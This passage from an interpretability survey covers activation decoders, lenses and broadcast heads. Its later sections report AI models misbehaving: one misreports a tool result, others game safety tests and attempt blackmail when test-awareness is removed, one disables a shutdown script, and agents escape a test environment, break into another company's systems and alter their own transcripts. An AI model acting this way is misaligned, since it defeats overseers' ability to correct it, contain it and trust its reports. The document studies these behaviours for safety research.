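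If both models start as plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the team first trains them on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor best recovers the activation. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

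To test whether the descriptions relate to what the model does, the team returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. One new second line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled.

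Putting "mouse" into the description may have just made the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment is less open to this objection. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit didn't mention any number. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear on the public version of the model.

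NLAs also require a lot of compute. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's description for a text about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were true more often than statements about details. They also found that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. So they look for recurring themes and check important findings with other methods.

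Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They asked another language model to answer questions about a text from the description alone, to pick the text's real continuation from ten options, and to check every statement in the description against the text:

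| Model described | Questions about the text answered correctly | Right continuation chosen | Statements unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the text, but most of their individual statements are wrong or have no basis in it. The last column may slightly overstate the problem, because a statement about the model's expectations could be true even if nothing in the text supports it.

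Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues trained their own three NLAs, unsupported statements and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a problem with the goal itself. For reconstruction, a description has to identify the activation, but it doesn't have to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a king named Jungjong" for every text about Korean court records. The reconstructor would learn what the phrase stands for and rebuild the activation well, even when the text mentions no king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. That is good evidence against a code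 in the choice of words, but a false statement about a king would remain after translation. They also found that deleting true statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so truth does improve the score to some extent, but the effect was too noisy to check individual statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score is still the main standard that users of NLAs apply.

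The score can also fail to reward a true statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is still zero and its expected error stays the same. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the description "horizontal" favors "right". In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth of confabulation, though it still doesn't reward truth directly.

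*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds a reward for accuracy. The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, instead of one activation from one layer. For a short period at the end of training, a language model checks the descriptions against the text and adjusts the reward for true and false statements. This made the checkable statements substantially more accurate. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, which is another way to avoid false statements.

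NLAs also seem to do more than repeat the text. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language, a book's period and a blogger's age from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But with longer training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and included plausible methods for maths problems less often, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

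Scores on one test barely improved after early training, whatever the researchers changed. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and the description of the model's activation had to show whether the mark had caused its mistake. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

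## Can reading activations reveal an unknown circuit?

Lenses and activation decoders don't need a chosen task or corrupted prompts, so they might seem ideal for finding mechanisms that nobody has thought to look for. But there is a simple argument that they cannot identify a circuit by themselves:

1. An inspection method reports what a model represents at one layer and token position.
2. A circuit is a set of causal connections between places, such as a head that carries a name from one token to another.
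3. Two models can represent the same things at every place and still have different connections.
4. Readings alone therefore cannot show which circuit a model uses.

The first two premises are close to definitions. The third is easiest to see in an example.

### Two models with the same readings

Imagine two tiny models that complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Each has a stream of three numbers, $d$, $t$ and $a$, which become the scores of "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" after the last layer. A prompt about Dallas starts the stream at (1, 0, 0), and any other prompt starts it at (0, 0, 0). In both models, layer 1 adds $d$ to $t$. Layer 2 adds $2t$ to $a$ in the first model and $2d$ to $a$ in the second:

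| Stream $(d, t, a)$ | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| After layer 2, if someone sets $t$ to 0 after layer 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |

The first model computes the state and uses it to find the capital. The second also computes the state, but maps Dallas directly to Austin without using it. The logit lens gives the same readings for both models at every layer and on every prompt, and so does the Jacobian lens, even though researchers calculate it from causal effects. After layer 1, the Jacobian lens gives "Austin" a score of $a + 2t$ in the first model and $a + 2d$ in the second, and both equal 2 on a prompt about Dallas. An activation decoder would receive the same activations from both models, so it could not distinguish them either.

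Setting $t$ to zero separates the models, because only the first one then loses "Austin". Comparing the weights of layer 2 would also work.

Real models rarely tie two quantities together this exactly. If a model often answered "Austin" when "Texas" was missing from its activations, that would be evidence against the first circuit. Reading activations can therefore rule out some explanations and suggest others, but confirming a connection requires intervening on the model or inspecting its weights.

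### A word the model uses in some tasks and ignores in others

The same reading can also accompany different computations within one real model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and set it several tasks. They then swapped the lens direction for the passage's language with that of another language, across the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage and a swap to French:

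| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

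The team repeated the experiment with eight passages. The language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates across tasks. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or answer a question that depended on it. It made little difference when the model continued the passage or looked for a change of language.

The swap shows that the model did not need "Spanish" at the question's tokens to write in Spanish, though someone who read the word in the lens while the model was continuing the passage might reasonably conclude that this representation was making it do so. The team did not swap the word at positions inside the passage, so the model may still have used it there.

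A model can also use a property without the property's name appearing in the lens. Given a passage that called for an adjective, the model continued it with "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the readings. When the team instead asked which part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage, so the question alone determined whether the label appeared.

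### A count that did not appear in the lens

The same team found a clearer case with passages whose lines all break at about the same width. The model continues these passages by starting a new line at roughly the right column, so it must track the line's length in some form. But on one passage, the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the team also swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the matching numbers in the sixties, this time at every position, the line still broke in the same place.

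They then asked the model for the count directly, and it answered 46. Numbers now appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at still more positions, although the model didn't have to output one. It answered F, for a number in the forties, and the swap changed this to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

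The model can therefore put its information about line length into words when a question requires it, but it doesn't need those words to break lines. Anyone who relied on the lens to decide which quantities to trace would have missed line length.

Researchers had already found structure behind this behaviour by other means. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, listed on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, found geometric structure underlying the mechanisms of a counting task. It dates from October 2025, nine months before Anthropic published the Jacobian lens. The researchers chose the task before looking for its mechanism, as in an ordinary circuit search.

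It is unclear why the numbers were missing from the lens. The model may store line length in a form that does not match the directions for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why swapping small numbers often failed in another experiment. If so, a better lens might recover the count. But the model could also handle some information in ways that don't correspond even roughly to words, and no list of vocabulary tokens would reveal that information.

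To estimate how much of the model's work depends on what the lens shows, the team removed the ten most active lens directions at every position through a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to output. The removal changed the model's predictions much less on most ordinary text than on two-step reasoning questions. Scores hardly fell for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and judging whether sentences are acceptable, but scores for translation, writing sonnets and two-step reasoning fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

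Lens readings are therefore most likely to help find circuits for multi-step reasoning and least likely to help with routine processing. This matters for safety because a harmful behaviour might become routine with practice, and the team says it might then not pass through the representations the lens detects.

### From lens directions to broadcast heads

Readings have nevertheless led researchers towards a mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They started its reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, and the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The same word was already near the top of the lens list at a comma in the user's message.

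The team guessed that the model was getting its answer from what the lens showed at that earlier point. To test this, they added the lens direction for another concept, such as "lightning", to the activations on the user's message. The model then reported that concept in most trials, and used the word only where it had to name the thought.

This comes close to discovering a connection by reading activations. The same word appeared at two tokens, which suggested that information had moved between them, and an intervention confirmed it. But the intervention did not show which components moved the information.

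A further experiment identified some of them. The idea came from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which proposes that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. If language models have something similar, some attention heads might specialise in taking the concepts that the lens detects at one token and copying them to others.

The team scored each head in two ways, using its OV matrix. The first score, gain, measures how strongly the head transmits lens directions compared with random ones:

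$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert W_{OV}\,v\rVert \text{ over lens directions } v}{\text{average of } \lVert W_{OV}\,r\rVert \text{ over random directions } r}$$

The second score, label preservation, measures whether each concept stays recognisable. Suppose a head receives the direction for "spider". The concept scores 1 if the head's output is more similar to "spider" than to any other lens direction, and 1/3 if "spider" is only the third most similar. The team averaged these scores and compared the average with the same measurement for random directions, so a head that copies everything gets no credit.

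They ranked the heads on both scores, judged each head by the worse of its two ranks, and kept the best 1% from the layers where lens readings are most meaningful. They call these broadcast heads. As a check, they repeated the selection once with a random rotation of the lens directions and once with the directions in which MLP neurons write. Neither produced a comparably distinct group of heads.

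Finally, they set the broadcast heads' outputs to zero at every token. For comparison, they did the same to random sets of equally many heads from the same layers:

| | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that stayed in the top 25, in the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the model's top prediction changed | 5% | 2% |
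| Rate of reporting an injected concept (normally 0.54) | 0.09 | slightly above normal |

The last row is strong evidence that these heads matter for reporting injected concepts. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the result, because removing the same number of random heads did not reduce the reports.

Whether this is a new circuit depends on how strictly the term is defined. The team found a previously undescribed group of heads with a shared function and showed that a behaviour depends on it. By Wang and colleagues' standards, this is at most part of a circuit. Removing the heads together does not show whether each one is necessary, or whether the group could produce a report with the rest of the model disabled. A full account would also have to identify the parts that write a concept before these heads copy it and those that later turn it into an answer.

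The heads also seem to contribute to more than one behaviour. Removing the strongest lens directions made the model describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language, and removing the broadcast heads had about a third of this effect. They may therefore resemble the general-purpose components that Li and Subramani found in circuits for unrelated tasks.

Most of the steps that led to this result went beyond inspection. People looked for the heads because a theory of the brain suggested that they might exist. The lens made the search possible by providing directions to test, but the team chose the heads from their weights rather than by reading a list of words, and did not read the activations for any prompt. The team needed ablation to show that the heads matter.

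### From a decoder's description to a mechanism

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from a reading of the model's activations and traced it to a possible mechanism. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the output was surprising. In one test, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

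Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to this stored answer. The team then checked this with an attribution graph, which showed features for numbers ending in 91 on the original problem. When the model gave its answer, it attended to both this earlier result and the tool's output, but more strongly to the earlier result.

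The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The team therefore concluded that the model was registering the conflict and had not planned to deceive anyone.

In this case, reading the activations suggested where the information came from and where it went, and a circuit method provided the evidence that the two places were connected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this order because a decoder is a convenient source of hypotheses, which more demanding methods can then test. The result explains only one answer, and behavioural tests had already found the problem before anyone used the decoder. Still, it shows how a reading can shorten the search for a mechanism.

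### Finding a cause without a circuit

Another case from the same audit shows that a reading can be useful even if nobody looks for a circuit. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" does not seem to have been the cue, because the decoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

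In each of the five conversations examined, the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and the descriptions referred to that language well before the model began using it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the decoder was not just mentioning languages at random.

The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The team suspected that its training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to predict the user's first language from faint clues. The team searched for such pairs and found them.

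Finding the data is good evidence for the explanation, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test. The explanation covers how the model learned the behaviour, but it does not identify the heads or neurons that turned a faint clue into a reply in Russian. The team did not need to know these to find the faulty data.

Activation oracles can also detect a problem without revealing the mechanism behind it. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to identify which components produced an activation, so there is little reason to expect it to describe a circuit accurately. It can still help researchers decide what to investigate. The team fine-tuned models to give bad advice, such as encouraging risky investments, then gave the oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same harmless prompt. In one example, the oracle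 identified the risky financial advice even though the prompt had nothing to do with it.

This helps researchers choose which behaviour to study, a step that circuit searches leave to people. If an oracle's output indicates that a model has learned to recommend risky investments, researchers can write prompts that bring out the behaviour and search for the parts of the model responsible. However, the method requires a copy of the model from before the change.

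### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

If readings can identify problems and help fix them, a laboratory might decide that it does not need a complete account of a model's circuits. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse engineer models completely to solving specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

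One reason is that complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach, while partial understanding has already proved useful. Henry (2026) quotes a second reason from the post in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, which is that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models that reason at length and act as agents in complicated environments. A method that explains how a model finds the capital of Texas may not help much with an agent that has spent hours on a task.

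Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction representing awareness of being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This simple method did not require identifying a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

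The team had also been disappointed by its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations and how few features they used to do it. In hindsight, they could infer little from improvements on these measures about whether the features were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

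They now recommend choosing a task that would provide evidence of real progress and trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation without examining any activations.

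This approach suits problems that people have already noticed. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders have helped researchers discover unexpected things, including a model's hidden goal and signs of planning, but they think someone who already knows what to study will usually do better by building a dataset for it. The pivot is therefore stronger evidence against using complicated methods to answer questions that simpler ones can settle than against using interpretability to make discoveries.

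The team is also less dismissive of ambitious work than some accounts suggest. The team writes in its post that complete reverse engineering might still succeed with enough time and investment, and that some researchers should continue to pursue it. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, by contrast, writes that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

### Why Anthropic followed

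Anthropic's interpretability team announced on December 3, 2026 that its priorities had shifted in a similar way over the previous year. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

People may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the important thinking happens inside the model, monitors will have to examine activations.

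Another reason is that companies increasingly have to investigate what their models have already done. Henry describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from two AI risk research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. As far as Henry could tell from the published reports, nobody had examined the model's activations.

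Inspection methods suit this kind of work because they can expose information that is missing from a model's output. In one of Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 is given information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens, which suggested that the model represented the situation as artificial. When they removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that identified the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The team learned, without tracing a circuit, that the earlier absence of blackmail depended partly on the model recognising the test.

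### What defenders of circuit work reply

Some critics think this way of choosing projects will prevent important discoveries. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance, so researchers should not judge basic science by its expected effects over the next ten years. Another replies that most progress comes from smaller improvements. Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should follow its curiosity, and say their team disagrees about how much. But they think researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because they enjoy it.

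The online essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that interpretability methods take extra work and, under the new approach, have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. The research that survives is whatever scores well, which may not improve understanding. The essay adds that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may invent the thoughts that researchers want to monitor. That criticism is too harsh on the evidence from Opus 4.6, where the descriptions led researchers to faulty training data and a mechanism they could check, but it is a fair warning about relying on unchecked descriptions.

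Cammarata is more optimistic. If he is right that most neurons are understandable, researchers can study a network's own parts and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. In a discussion under *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), J Bostock adds that researchers could then trace circuits without training transcoders, as Arora and colleagues did for the question about Dallas. Africa calls the most optimistic version of Cammarata's view highly speculative.

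The experiments on line length provide a better reason to continue some circuit research. Suppose a laboratory monitors a model with a lens and sees nothing suspicious. The model may have no harmful plan, or it may be using information that the lens does not show, as it does when it breaks lines. More lens readings cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers know that the line-length count exists because it affects the model's behaviour. A harmful computation might not affect behaviour until it was too late, so researchers would need to understand enough of the mechanism to know where to monitor.
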